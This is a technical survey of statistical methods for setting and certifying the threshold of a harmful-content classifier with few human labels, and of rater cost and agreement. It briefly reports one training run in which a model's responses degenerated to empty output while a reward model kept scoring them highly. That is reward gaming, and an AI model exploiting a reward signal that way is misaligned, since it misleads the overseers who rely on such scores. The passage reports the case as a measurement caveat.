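An anytime-valid certificate holds at every sample size at once, so the operator can check it continuously and stop at any point. Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024), in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, build one from a betting game, and name the cutoff of a language model's safety classifier as a possible use. For each candidate threshold, an imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the error rate is below the target α. After each example, the stake is multiplied by

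1 + λ × (α − error)

where the error is 1 if the threshold gets the example wrong and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet. If the true error rate is α or more, the bets lose money or break even on average. By a result called Ville's inequality, the gambler then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. A threshold whose stake reaches 20 therefore has its certificate, at 95% confidence. This running stake is an example of an e-process.

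With fully labelled harmful examples and a 5% miss-rate target, the largest permitted bet is λ = 1/0.95. Each example without a miss multiplies the stake by 1/0.95, so the stake passes 20 after 59 of them, the same number as under the order-statistic rule. But a single miss reduces the stake to zero. With λ = 0.5, the gambler needs 122 examples if there are no misses and 149 if there is one, compared with 93 for a fixed plan that tolerates one miss. The gambler can change the bet after every example, as long as the choice depends only on earlier results.

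The operator can test many thresholds on the same labels without dividing the 5% among them, provided the thresholds are tested in order, as in Learn Then Test.

In active selection, the operator looks at each new message, chooses a labelling probability *q* and sends the message to a rater with that probability. An error on a labelled message gets a weight of 1/*q*, and an unlabelled message counts as no error. Xu and colleagues show that the best *q* is approximately proportional to the standard deviation of the error, given what the operator can see. For missed harm, this means labelling an allowed message with a 1% chance of harm about ten times as often as one with a 0.01% chance. The classifier's own predictions can reduce the variance further. Bad predictions make the stake grow more slowly, but they don't invalidate the certificate.

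The experiments used an error target of 10% and a budget to label 30% of items. In a simulation and on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, active selection got closer to the best setting than random selection with the same number of labels. All the methods kept the rate of unsafe settings below 5%. None of the tests used moderation data.

These savings don't carry over to the running example. Xu and colleagues measure errors as a share of all traffic, so a 5% miss rate at a known base rate of 1% becomes a target of 0.05%. Every message must also have some minimum chance of being labelled, and the largest safe bet shrinks with that minimum. If the minimum is 1%, an error can count as 100, so the bet has to be about 100 times smaller and the stake takes about 100 times as many messages to reach 20. This cancels the saving from labelling as few as 1% of messages. However the operator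 sets the probabilities, this construction needs at least about 5,990 labels on average, almost the same as random labelling.

A later method by Hultberg and colleagues replaces the gambler with a formula for the safety margin, but does not use active selection. For a 5% miss rate at 95% confidence, the formula gives no usable threshold until there are 138 harmful examples, which takes about 13,800 random labels. With 1,000 harmful examples, it allows about 25 misses, compared with 38 for a certificate the operator checks only once. They prove that no margin of this kind can shrink faster and remain valid at every sample size.

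*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) runs a separate e-process for each of 15 thresholds on a language model's confidence. It counts errors only among the answers the system acts on, so its error rate resembles a false omission rate more than a miss rate. *Active Hypothesis Testing under Computational Budgets* (2025) generalises Xu and colleagues' method for combining easily obtained evidence with evidence that is harder to obtain. Its guarantee holds even if the easily obtained evidence is completely misleading about the other kind.

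### Machine labels corrected by human labels

A second language model can label millions of messages cheaply, but its mistakes would bias any total based on its labels alone. Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human labels to measure and remove this bias. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced the method, which estimates a harm rate as

average machine label on *N* messages + average of (human label − machine label) on *n* messages

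If the machine marks 2.9% of all messages as harmful, and its labels average 1.9 percentage points too high on the messages people have checked, the estimate is 1.0%. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give its variance as

(variance of machine labels) / *N* + (variance of human − machine) / *n*

With enough machine labels, the first term nearly disappears. The method then improves on human labels alone only if the disagreements vary less than the human labels, which isn't guaranteed when harm is rare. *PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by multiplying the machine labels by a weight chosen to minimise the variance. The number of human labels needed then falls by a fraction of about *R*², the squared correlation between human and machine labels.

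For example, an operator might want to estimate a 1% base rate to within 0.2 percentage points with 95% confidence. The first machine in the table below is the original classifier at its threshold of 0.7, with a 10% miss rate and a 2% false alarm rate. The second is an invented judge model with a 5% miss rate and a 0.1% false alarm rate:

| Method | Human labels needed |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 9,500 |
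| Classifier, full weight | 19,600 |
| Classifier, best weight (*R*² = 0.27) | 6,900 |
| Judge model, best weight (*R*² = 0.86) | 1,300 |

At full weight, the classifier's false alarms double the cost, because there are twice as many of them as real cases. Using the judge model reduces the number of labels needed by 86%, mostly because it raises few false alarms.

The saving is smaller for the harmful messages that the classifier misses, which are 10 of the 9,712 it allows. If the judge model catches half of these difficult cases and still has a 0.1% false alarm rate, *R*² is only 0.17. The result is also not a guarantee, because the confidence intervals rely on large samples and a few thousand labels from this group would contain only a few harmful messages.

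The correction also treats human labels as the truth. If a rater and the judge model both accept a harmful message, their labels don't differ and the correction removes nothing. Suppose 6 of the 10 missed messages use a coded phrase that neither the raters nor the judge model recognise. The estimated miss rate will approach 4 in 94, or 4.3%, and the system will appear to meet the 5% target although it misses 10%. Human labels alone would have the same bias. But when only the humans are wrong, their disagreements with the judge model may prompt somebody to look again, whereas shared errors produce no disagreements to investigate.

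*Active Statistical Inference* (2024) combines machine labels with active selection by sending people the items on which the model is least certain. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, give the variance of the resulting estimate:

(1/*n*) × [Var(Y) + E((Y − f)² × (1/π − 1))]

Here *n* is the number of all items, *Y* is the human label, *f* is the machine label and π is the chance of asking a person. Items with a wrong but high-confidence machine label are dangerous because the error is large and π is small. Active selection did worse than uniform sampling when Li and colleagues used a model trained on too few examples to estimate a presidential candidate's approval rate from survey data. They fixed this by mixing the two kinds of selection in the best proportions they could estimate from the data, with extra caution in case the error estimates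 were wrong.

### Deciding message by message

Some systems have to decide immediately whether to label a text themselves or call an expert. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, AISTATS 2026) studies this choice when the system is never told whether its guesses were right. Its Conservative Hull-based Classifier represents each text as a point and draws the smallest convex shape around all the points that experts have given the same label. The classifier guesses when a new text falls inside one of these shapes and calls an expert otherwise.

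With a single score, the shapes are intervals. If experts have labelled messages from 0.02 to 0.45 harmless and from 0.71 to 0.98 harmful, a message at 0.60 goes to an expert, whose answer extends one of the intervals. Each message sent to an expert has the highest or lowest score so far in its class. For 10,000 messages in random order, 100 of them harmful, experts label about 28 on average if the score separates the classes perfectly. Réveillard and colleagues prove that the loss compared with free access to the expert grows with log *T* for *T* messages, and that no method can achieve slower growth in one dimension.

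When the classes overlap, as they do in the running example, the harmless interval soon covers scores where some messages are harmful, and the system never detects its mistakes there. In *d* dimensions the bound grows with (log *T*)^*d*, so it is useless for text representations with hundreds of dimensions. For these representations, the paper proposes a method that guesses from the centres of the known classes, and proves a bound under stronger assumptions about how the texts cluster. Neither method provides a guarantee on the miss rate.

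After certifying a threshold, an operator may want to keep buying a few labels to check that the risk has not risen. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, shows that any rule based only on past labels cannot detect a change until the next label arrives. If raters label 1% of messages, the wait can be about 100 messages. Requesting extra labels when inputs look unusual can avoid this wait, provided that the harmful change also alters the inputs.

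When harm is rare, this wait is a small part of the delay. Suppose the operator permits 0.05% of all messages to be both harmful and allowed, and accepts about one false alarm per million messages. If that share doubles to 0.1%, Cao's formula gives a detection delay of about 71,000 messages, even if raters label every one.

Unusual inputs are also an unreliable sign of danger. Cao tested an income-prediction model on survey data from different parts of the United States. Inputs from South Dakota and Washington, DC differed from California's by similar amounts, but the error rate rose from 17.1% in California to 27.8% in South Dakota and fell to 14.9% in Washington, DC. The trigger stays within its labelling budget only while traffic looks like the original data, so a harmless shift can make it send almost every message for labelling.

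## Experiments on stored labels: small calibration sets and active selection

Researchers can test a threshold rule or a selection rule without hiring raters by running it on a dataset that people have already labelled. They reveal some of the stored labels to the rule, as if they had just bought them, and use the rest to measure how well it performs. These experiments use real text and real classifier scores, which most simulations lack. But the dataset contains only the answers people once gave, so the experiments can't measure how long raters take or whether raters would give the same answer twice.

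### Three threshold rules on six datasets

Messoudi and Mansar compared three ways of keeping the false omission rate under a budget:

- The naive rule sets the threshold equal to the budget, for example 0.15 for a budget of 15%. It needs no labels and would be safe if the scores were perfectly calibrated.
- The empirical rule takes the threshold with the fewest false alarms among those that meet the budget on the calibration set, with no safety margin.
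- Learn Then Test adds the safety margin described earlier, here at 90% confidence.

Two of the datasets contain prompts for moderation, one contains attempts to hijack a model's instructions, one contains records of AI agents at work, and two are about document relevance. The calibration sets had 250 to 1,051 items. With up to eight classifiers per dataset and six budgets from 5% to 50%, there were 282 settings in all. The table leaves out settings where a rule found no threshold or allowed no test items:

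| Rule | Settings with a result | Over budget on test data | Average excess (points) | Worst excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 250 | 42.0% | 7.1 | 73.3 |
| Empirical | 209 | 51.7% | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Learn Then Test | 153 | 7.8% | 0.1 | 3.5 |

The empirical rule went over budget about half the time, as it did in the simulations by Tong and colleagues, but usually only slightly. The naive rule went over less often but by much more.

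The 7.8% somewhat overstates how well Learn Then Test did, because it excludes the 129 of 282 settings in which the procedure certified no threshold and the system would have to block everything. Those settings were probably harder, and the other two rules were often scored on them. As a share of all 282 settings, Learn Then Test still exceeded the budget in only 4%, compared with 37% for the naive rule and 38% for the empirical rule.

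The 7.8% also doesn't confirm the promised limit of 10%. The promise concerns the true false omission rate over many possible calibration samples, while the experiment measured the rate on one finite test set. A threshold whose true rate is just inside the budget will appear to exceed it nearly half the time. Messoudi and Mansar also split each dataset only once, with a single random seed, and reused the same calibration items for every classifier and budget, so one unlucky split could affect dozens of settings at once. Their confidence intervals come from resampling the test items while keeping the thresholds fixed, so they don't measure how much the thresholds would change with another calibration sample. Since the labels already exist, repeating the experiment on 50 random splits would cost very little.

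### The price in false alarms

These are the results for a 15% budget, with the false omission rate first and the false alarm rate second:

| Classifier and dataset | Naive | Empirical | Learn Then Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, WildGuardMix (moderation) | 3.3% / 31.3% | 16.2% / 1.9% | 12.8% / 3.2% |
| Jev, Aegis (moderation) | 20.8% / 16.2% | 23.1% / 14.7% | 11.7% / 33.0% |
| Jev, S-Labs (hijacking attempts) | 11.2% / 13.9% | 13.9% / 4.6% | 10.2% / 21.0% |
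| Qwen3Guard, Aegis | 38.4% / 6.8% | 18.2% / 27.2% | 11.5% / 39.3% |

On WildGuardMix, using labels cut Jev's false alarms from 31% to about 3%, and the safety margin added almost none. On Aegis, Learn Then Test blocked a third of harmless prompts, partly because meeting the budget required blocking more. The other two rules did not meet it. S-Labs shows the effect of requiring certainty more clearly, because the empirical threshold also met the budget there. Learn Then Test blocked 21.0% of harmless items, compared with 4.6% for the empirical threshold.

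Stricter budgets led to far more false alarms. For Jev on WildGuardMix, the false alarm rate under Learn Then Test rose from 3.2% at a 15% budget to 6.6% at 10% and 22.2% at 5%. At 5%, Learn Then Test certified a threshold for only 10 of the 47 combinations of classifier and dataset, and for none of the eight classifiers on Aegis.

The most abrupt change came with the smallest calibration set, which had 250 agent records. Tightening the budget from 15% to 10% raised the false alarm rate of a fine-tuned version of Kev, a small open model, from 10.7% to 87.0%. Testing thresholds in a fixed order can have this effect when there are few items. Suppose the 30 lowest-scoring calibration items include one harmful one. At a 10% budget the p-value is 0.18, so the procedure stops before reaching the higher thresholds. One harmful item among 38 would have passed. An operator can reduce this risk by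 starting the list at a threshold that allows more items, chosen from earlier scores before looking at any calibration labels.

Certification may also fail because the classifier is too weak. Messoudi and Mansar fine-tuned Kev on 9,988 labelled examples, mostly from the training splits of the same datasets. With the same calibration sets, the number of settings with a certified threshold rose from 13 to 31 out of 36. On WildGuardMix at a 15% budget, the false alarm rate fell from 58% to 18%. An operator whose certified threshold blocks too much may therefore do better to use the next few thousand labels for training than for calibration, although the new scores will need their own calibration set.

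These sample sizes don't apply when harm is rare. The moderation and safety datasets were 44% to 67% harmful, so their calibration sets each contained roughly 120 to 525 harmful items. At a 1% base rate, finding that many would require labeling about 12,000 to 52,500 random items. Even a system that blocked nothing would meet all the budgets at that rate.

### Why 100 labels can seem enough

Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, tested how quickly a classifier improves as it gets more labels. They replaced the classifiers in 24 published language-processing papers with Jev and measured how far labels closed the gap between Jev's score without labels and the score of each paper's own method. The experiments with labels used 13 test configurations, several of them on hate speech or toxic advice.

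The simplest correction adds a fixed bias to each class. In a task with two classes, this is the same as moving the threshold, though to maximise a score instead of meeting an error target. More elaborate versions ask Jev rewritten or additional questions and combine its answers with a logistic regression. The table gives the median share of the gap closed:

| Labels | Class biases | Rewritten question | Optimised set of questions |
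|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9% | 8% | −2% |
| 100 | 22% | 22% | 10% |
| 250 | 26% | 36% | 42% |
| 400 | 23% | 39% | 57% |

The last two columns cover only eight and seven of the configurations, and the label counts exclude the labels used to find the questions. The optimised sets in the table don't show Jev any labelled examples. As expected, a correction with few adjustable numbers gets nearly all its improvement from the first 100 or so labels, while a more complicated one keeps improving. These medians are noisy, as the slight fall from 26% to 23% shows. Individual results also varied widely. With 400 labels, the class biases closed between −3% and 68% of the gap.

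This plateau doesn't justify stopping at 100 labels if the aim is a certificate. Near the best bias, a small error in the bias barely changes the score, so a rough estimate is enough. A certificate requires an upper limit on an error rate, and the margin between that limit and the measured rate keeps shrinking, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of relevant labels. If a classifier misses 5 of 100 harmful messages, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 10% at 95% confidence. If only 1% of messages are harmful, 100 random labels would include only about one harmful message.

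Šuppa and Kopčan tested one rule with a guarantee. They used Learn Then Test to choose a confidence level above which Jev answers alone, so that its accuracy on those items at least matches that of the published method. They chose the level on a random half of each test set, scored the other half, and repeated this 50 times so the results don't depend on a single split. When Jev answered everything, it was less accurate than the published method on six of the 13 test sets. On three of those six, it reached the published accuracy in most repetitions while answering 41% to 87% of items. They found no such level for the other three.

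A moderation team could use the same approach to decide which messages to send to human reviewers, but it would need a different error measure, because a classifier can be highly accurate and still miss harmful messages when they are rare. The calibration sets in this experiment could also be large. One of the three successful tests had 4,000 items, so choosing the confidence level took 2,000 labels.

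Jev also produces tied scores, which extra labels cannot separate, because it rounds its probabilities to two decimals. On a collection of requests to a digital assistant, Šuppa and Kopčan used a method that returns a set of possible meanings and may omit the right one at most 1% of the time. Jev had given the right meaning a probability of 0.00 on 1.8% of the calibration items, so the method could stay within 1% only by returning every possible meaning for every request, although Jev's first choice was right 92.6% of the time. Similarly, if more than 5% of harmful messages score 0.00, a threshold can keep the miss rate within 5% only by blocking everything.

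### Choosing which pairs to compare

Some operators will also buy comparisons, usually to train a better harm score. A collection of 1,000 messages contains 499,500 possible pairs, so someone has to choose which pairs raters should compare.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, studied this choice for reward models, which score a chatbot's responses from human comparisons. Their model represents each response as a list of numbers and learns a weight for each. The weighted sum serves as the response's hidden score in the Bradley–Terry model. After each batch of answers, the model has an estimated difference for every pair and a margin of error around it. Three rules use this information differently:

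- Uncertainty sampling picks the pair with the estimated difference closest to zero.
- D-optimal design picks the pair whose answer would most reduce the overall uncertainty about the weights. In practice this favours pairs with a large margin of error.
- Zhao and Jun's near-tie rule picks the pair for which the margin of error minus the size of the estimated difference is largest.

With invented numbers, the three rules choose three different pairs:

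| Pair | Estimated difference | Margin of error | Margin minus difference | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.8 | −0.2 | D-optimal design |
| B | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | Near-tie rule |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Uncertainty sampling |
| D | −1.2 | 0.4 | −0.8 | none |

The difference for pair A is poorly known, but even its lowest plausible value is above zero, so the winner is clear. The winner of pair C is unclear, but the range of plausible differences is already much narrower than it was. Pair B needs the largest reduction in uncertainty before its winner is clear.

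In theory, the near-tie rule can need far fewer answers than a rule based only on margins of error. Zhao and Jun consider *d* unrelated pairs, where one pair has a small difference ε and the rest have a difference of 1. The margin-of-error rule spreads questions almost evenly across the pairs and needs on the order of *d*/ε² answers. The near-tie rule stops selecting the easy pairs and needs on the order of *d* + 1/ε². For 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, these expressions equal 10,000 and 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This example suits the near-tie rule unusually well because only one pair is hard and answers about one pair give no information about the others.

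The near-tie rule also had an advantage on stored human labels. Zhao and Jun used Anthropic's collection of response pairs compared for helpfulness or harmlessness. They selected labels in batches of 50, trained only the final layer of weights on top of a fixed language model, and averaged the results of 50 runs. At equal numbers of labels, the near-tie rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than random selection and four other methods. D-optimal design did well early but then improved little because it did not use the answers, so an operator would gain most over it with a larger budget. Uncertainty sampling started slowly and eventually came close to the near-tie rule, so the gain over that method would be greatest with a small budget.

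One limitation of this test is that each pair has a single stored label, so repeated queries return the same answer. The theory assumes a fresh answer to each query, and that assumption matters most for near-ties, where two people may well disagree.

### When random pairs did as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. The researchers trained four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters by online Direct Preference Optimization, which adjusts a model directly from comparisons of its own responses. In each round, the model wrote several responses per prompt, a selection rule picked the pairs to label, and the model trained on the results. Other AI models, ranging from a weak reward model to GPT-5, supplied all the labels.

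The active rule first kept the prompts where the model was least certain what to write. It then picked the response pairs with the largest estimated difference in reward. Oh and colleagues measured how often a judge preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's.

Random selection gave a higher average win rate than active selection in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge. Each average rests on three runs, and many of the differences are small enough to be noise. With GPT-5 models as judges, random selection led in all six combinations, by 3 to 19 percentage points.

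Active selection was sometimes steadier than random selection. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness with Beaver, a safety reward model, random selection lowered its accuracy on general benchmarks by 9.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15.9. One collapsed run out of three would produce that pattern. Active selection left accuracy almost unchanged, with a standard deviation of 0.4. But on a general instruction-following task with a weak judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points on average under active selection, with a standard deviation of 18.9, and gained 1.1 under random selection.

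Some of the win rates are hard to trust. In one run with Beaver, Gemma-2B ended up returning empty responses to all 16 prompts in a sample, while its win rate rose above 70%. A reward model can keep giving such responses high scores even though a human rater would notice the problem at once.

Oh and colleagues also object that active selection is slow. A full cycle of writing candidates, choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection, a factor of 20.2. This objection is serious when a machine provides labels at very low cost, but weaker when people provide them. At an assumed $4 an hour for the processor, the extra 172 seconds cost about 19 cents, roughly half the price of one crowdworker judgement in the passage-ranking study by Yan and colleagues. Active selection would therefore pay for itself if it saved one human comparison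 per cycle, and a cycle can label a whole batch.

### Whether the two findings conflict

The experiments differ in almost everything except the question of whether to select pairs at random:

| | Zhao and Jun | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs preferred | uncertain winner | large estimated difference |
| Source of pairs | fixed collection | written by the model during training |
| Labels | people | AI models |
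| What was trained | final layer of a reward model | the language model itself |
| Success measured by | accuracy on held-out human choices | win rate and benchmark accuracy |

The results are compatible. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information in one answer is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of the more likely answer. This product is 0.25 for an exact tie and 0.045 for a difference of 3. If the estimated differences are roughly right, a rule that selects pairs with large differences mostly collects predictable answers and should struggle to beat random selection. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about near-ties. Oh and colleagues tested only one active method and say that others might behave differently.

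Their other suggested explanation is that a model's own fresh responses are already so informative that careful selection adds little. This could apply to near-ties too. A fixed log of messages, by contrast, contains many near-duplicates and obviously harmless items, so random pairs from it would probably waste more of a rater's time. If so, Zhao and Jun's experiment is the better guide for an operator who wants to improve a harm score using logged traffic. Neither experiment involved choosing a blocking threshold or measuring a miss rate. A direct test would compare near-tied and random pairs from the same log, using new human answers.

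### Why near-ties are informative and unreliable

Near-ties are both useful and hard to judge because a single answer is almost a coin toss. If two messages differ by 0.1 in hidden score, raters pick the more harmful one 52.5% of the time. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 2,400 independent answers would be enough to make the majority right with 95% confidence, compared with 11 for a difference of 2.0.

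However, an active method doesn't need to establish the winner of each pair. All messages share the same weights, so answers about hundreds of near-ties can together determine the weights. The Bradley–Terry model predicts split answers for these pairs, and one surprising answer moves the weights only a little.

Systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones. Suppose raters judge swearing more harshly than the written policy does, adding 0.3 to the apparent harm of any message that contains it. If only the less harmful message in a pair contains swearing and the true difference in harm is 2.0, the share of correct answers falls from 88% to 85%. If the true difference is 0.1, the share falls from 52.5% to 45%, and the majority is wrong however many people answer. Active selection directs the budget towards close pairs, where such a bias can decide the outcome, so the model may learn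 the bias faster than it would from random pairs. Including some random pairs, and some that experts have already judged, would help an operator notice the bias.

Comparing near-tied messages, like comparing any other items, doesn't show where blocking should begin. Zhao and Jun's rule can be adapted for this by replacing the second message with a fixed boundary, as the cost model of Dai and colleagues does with its zero point. The rater then labels each message directly, and the rule selects messages that could plausibly fall on either side of the boundary. For a tail target, the operator would still need random labels from the low-scoring traffic that this rule tends to skip.

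## Rater studies: speed, error and disagreement

Studies that timed raters found that comparing two items was much faster than rating one for some pictures, but usually little or no faster for text, because comparing doubles the reading. Many researchers assume that comparing is easier. For example, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason for showing raters two driving paths side by side in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*

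### How long each answer takes

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, gave each of seven tasks to 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Some people, chosen at random, rated each item with a number. The others saw the same items in pairs and picked the one with the higher value. Comparing took 27% to 73% less time than rating, depending on the task.

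These times cover whole tasks, and pairing the items halves the number of answers. Twenty search results, for example, make only ten pairs. The response counts in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020), which reanalyses six of the tasks, fit this pattern. Dividing each median time by the number of answers removes much of the advantage:

| Task | Seconds per comparison | Seconds per rating | Errors in comparisons | Errors in ratings turned into comparisons |
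|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of advertising taglines | 50 | 34 | 29% | 31% |
| Relevance of search results | 10.5 | 9.3 | 22% | 27% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 13.2 | 13.4 | 20% | 31% |
| Ages of people in photographs | 6.2 | 7.0 | 13% | 17% |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 36 | 66 | 40% | 46% |
| Distances between cities | 10.5 | 19 | 17% | 46% |

The first two tasks have no right answer, so their error figures measure how often people disagreed. Comparisons saved a lot of time per answer only when a rating required counting or estimating a distance. They took longer than ratings for taglines and search results, which call for an opinion, as safety judgements often do. Comparisons would probably do even worse on time against yes or no labels, which are likely quicker to give than a score out of 100.

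Hui and Berberich (2021), in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, timed reading and deciding separately by having crowdworkers click a button when they finished reading. The workers judged 144 web pages, 12 for each of 12 search queries, either by grading single pages or by choosing the more relevant of two. They took 1.8 seconds on average to choose between two pages and 2.6 seconds to grade one. But reading two pages took about 11 seconds longer than reading one, so a comparison took 34 seconds in total and a grade took 24.

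In an earlier study that Hui and Berberich cite, trained judges took 40% less time to compare two documents than to grade one. Those judges compared every pair of documents for a query, so they probably remembered most documents from earlier pairs. A moderation team might get a similar saving by comparing many messages with the same few reference messages.

For pictures, the time saved by comparing instead of rating also depends on how long people need to look. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), five raters took 25 to 29 seconds to rate a picture, 14 seconds to compare two abstract pictures and 7.5 seconds to compare two representational ones. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight participants took about 10 seconds to rate how well a caption fitted an image, and comparisons were only slightly faster because they required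 about twice as much reading. Both studies are too small to give a reliable ratio of rating time to comparison time.

The closest test to a moderation task found comparisons more expensive than labels or ratings. Poletto, Basile and colleagues (2019), in *Annotating Hate Speech*, had crowdworkers judge the same 4,000 Italian tweets in three ways: a yes or no label, a five-point scale, and best–worst scaling. For best–worst scaling, raters saw four tweets at a time and picked the most and least hateful. The five-point scale cost almost the same as yes or no labels but took about twice as long. Best–worst scaling took the most money and time. Each tweet appeared in four different groups, so covering the collection once meant reading four times as many tweets.

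### Whether comparisons are more consistent

The evidence for comparisons is stronger on consistency. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) used best–worst scaling and a nine-point rating scale to collect judgements of how positive or negative 3,207 words and short phrases were. For each method, they split the answers at random into two halves and ranked the terms separately from each half. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.98 for best–worst scaling and 0.95 for the rating scale.

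Best–worst scaling reached the same 0.95 with 30% as many answers, but each answer required raters to read four terms and make two choices, instead of reading and rating one term. In each half, best–worst scaling needed three answers per term, or 12 readings and 6 choices, while the rating method needed ten answers, or 10 readings and 10 ratings. The extra reading hardly matters for single words, but it would for paragraphs. Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not measure how long raters took.

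The advantage was largest for tricky phrases. For positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the two halves correlated at 0.79 under best–worst scaling and only 0.17 under ratings. Moderators also see sentences whose literal words are misleading, such as one that quotes an insult to condemn it, so comparisons might help with those.

Other studies measure agreement between raters with kappa, which corrects for the matches that would happen by luck:

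kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. In the experiment by Hui and Berberich, kappa was 0.50 for comparisons and 0.27 for grades reduced to "relevant" or "not relevant". But when judges could also call two pages equally relevant, kappa for comparisons fell to 0.25. Much of the apparent advantage of comparisons may therefore come from offering only two answers.

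*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a fairer test. Fifteen experts, five for each of three categories, rated and compared 150 Chinese paintings. The researchers converted each expert's ratings into comparisons of the same pairs, allowing ties in both the real and converted comparisons. Agreement (kappa) was 0.37 for the real comparisons and 0.31 for the converted ratings. The experts had rated all the paintings before comparing them, so familiarity may have helped with the comparisons.

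The gain in agreement took much more time. The experts spent about 7 hours rating and 108 hours comparing, because every 50 paintings produced 612 pairs. One expert's comparisons took 7.2 hours and gave a ranking that correlated at 0.86 with the comparison ranking of all five experts. Three experts' ratings took about 1.4 hours and correlated at 0.91 with the rating ranking of all five. The two benchmarks differ, but the result suggests that hiring more people to rate can be a better use of time than asking one person to compare.

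Asking raters to point out specific problems may matter more than showing them two items. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators judge machine translations in three ways, with three translators per passage. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa:

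| Method | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Mark errors in one translation at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Choose the better of two translations | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Mark errors in two translations side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |

Song and colleagues estimate that simply choosing between translations cost about a third less than marking errors in one translation, but it barely improved agreement between raters. That ratio does not apply to safety labels, because a yes-or-no verdict takes much less work than marking every error.

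### Agreement on safety judgements

*BeaverTails* (2023), the largest set of safety judgements in this evidence, collects questions and chatbot answers from the same project as the Safe RLHF data. In its larger version, an average of 3.34 crowdworkers judged each question and answer. Contrary to the usual claim, they agreed more often on whether an answer was safe (82%) than on which of two answers was more harmless (61%). If these figures are the share of pairs of workers who agreed, and workers could not choose a tie, the kappas are about 0.63 and 0.22.

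The gap does not prove that comparisons are inherently less reliable. The two answers in each pair responded to the same question, so in many pairs they were probably almost equally harmful or harmless. The workers also checked 14 categories of harm before giving a safety label, which may have made those labels more consistent. But an operator who buys comparisons of similar messages should expect the same difficulty.

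A high agreement rate can also be misleading, because raters who put most items in one class will often agree by chance. If two raters each marked a random 2% of messages as harmful without reading them, they would agree 96% of the time. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) had a language model apply a written policy to two safety datasets and compared its verdicts with the human labels. The model's verdicts matched the human labels on 92.0% of items in PKU-SafeRLHF and 93.0% in WildGuardMix, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was higher for PKU-SafeRLHF, at 0.84 against 0.77. WildGuardMix had more items of one class, so about 70% of its labels would have matched by chance, compared with 50% in PKU-SafeRLHF.

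### What random errors cost

Suppose that a share *p* of careful answers would be "harmful", and that every answer flips with probability η, whichever way it should have gone. The observed share is then

p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η = η + (1 − 2η)p

A difference of 10 percentage points in *p* shrinks to 6 points when η is 20%. The number of answers needed to measure a difference grows with its inverse square, so errors multiply the sample size by about 1/(1 − 2η)²:

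| Chance that an answer flips | Multiplier | Answers to estimate a share near 50% within 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 384 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 600 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 1,067 |
| 30% | 6.25 | 2,401 |
| 40% | 25 | 9,604 |

If all disagreement comes from independent flips, an operator can estimate the multiplier from agreement alone. Two raters then agree with probability *a* = (1 − η)² + η², where η is the flip rate, and the multiplier is 1/(2*a* − 1). For *BeaverTails*, this implies a flip rate of about 10% and a multiplier of 1.6 for safety labels, and about 27% and 4.6 for comparisons. These figures are rough, because some of the disagreement surely reflects different opinions.

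### When comparisons pay for themselves

An operator replaces direct labels with comparisons to save money, so the break-even price depends on how many labels each comparison saves and how reliable the two kinds of answer are. The comparisons are worth buying if

price of a comparison / price of a label < (labels saved / comparisons needed) × (multiplier for labels / multiplier for comparisons)

In the running example, comparing messages with random reference messages saves 0.47 labels per comparison. If both kinds of answer are equally reliable, comparisons save money only if each costs less than 47% as much as a label. With the error rates implied by *BeaverTails*, the limit falls to 16%. This second figure is probably too strict, because a message and its reference would usually differ more than two answers to the same question do. Methods that use far more comparisons, such as Rank-Search,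 save money only if comparisons are much cheaper.

Measured times rarely meet even the easier condition, which limits a comparison to 47% of the time a grade takes. In the study by Hui and Berberich, a comparison took 141% as long as a grade. The lowest ratio in the table of tasks from Shah and colleagues was 55%. Only the representational pictures in the art study, at 26%, would have met the condition.

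Comparisons could still save money if direct labels were very unreliable. When the two are equally reliable, a comparison can never be worth more than a label, because each saved label requires at least one comparison. But if 20% of labels were wrong and comparisons were perfect, a comparison could be worth up to 2.8 times the price of a label. Shah and colleagues recommend measuring both error rates on a few items with known answers before choosing. In their data, ratings gave slightly better estimates of the number of spelling mistakes, but comparisons gave much better estimates of distances, where the ratings contained far more errors.

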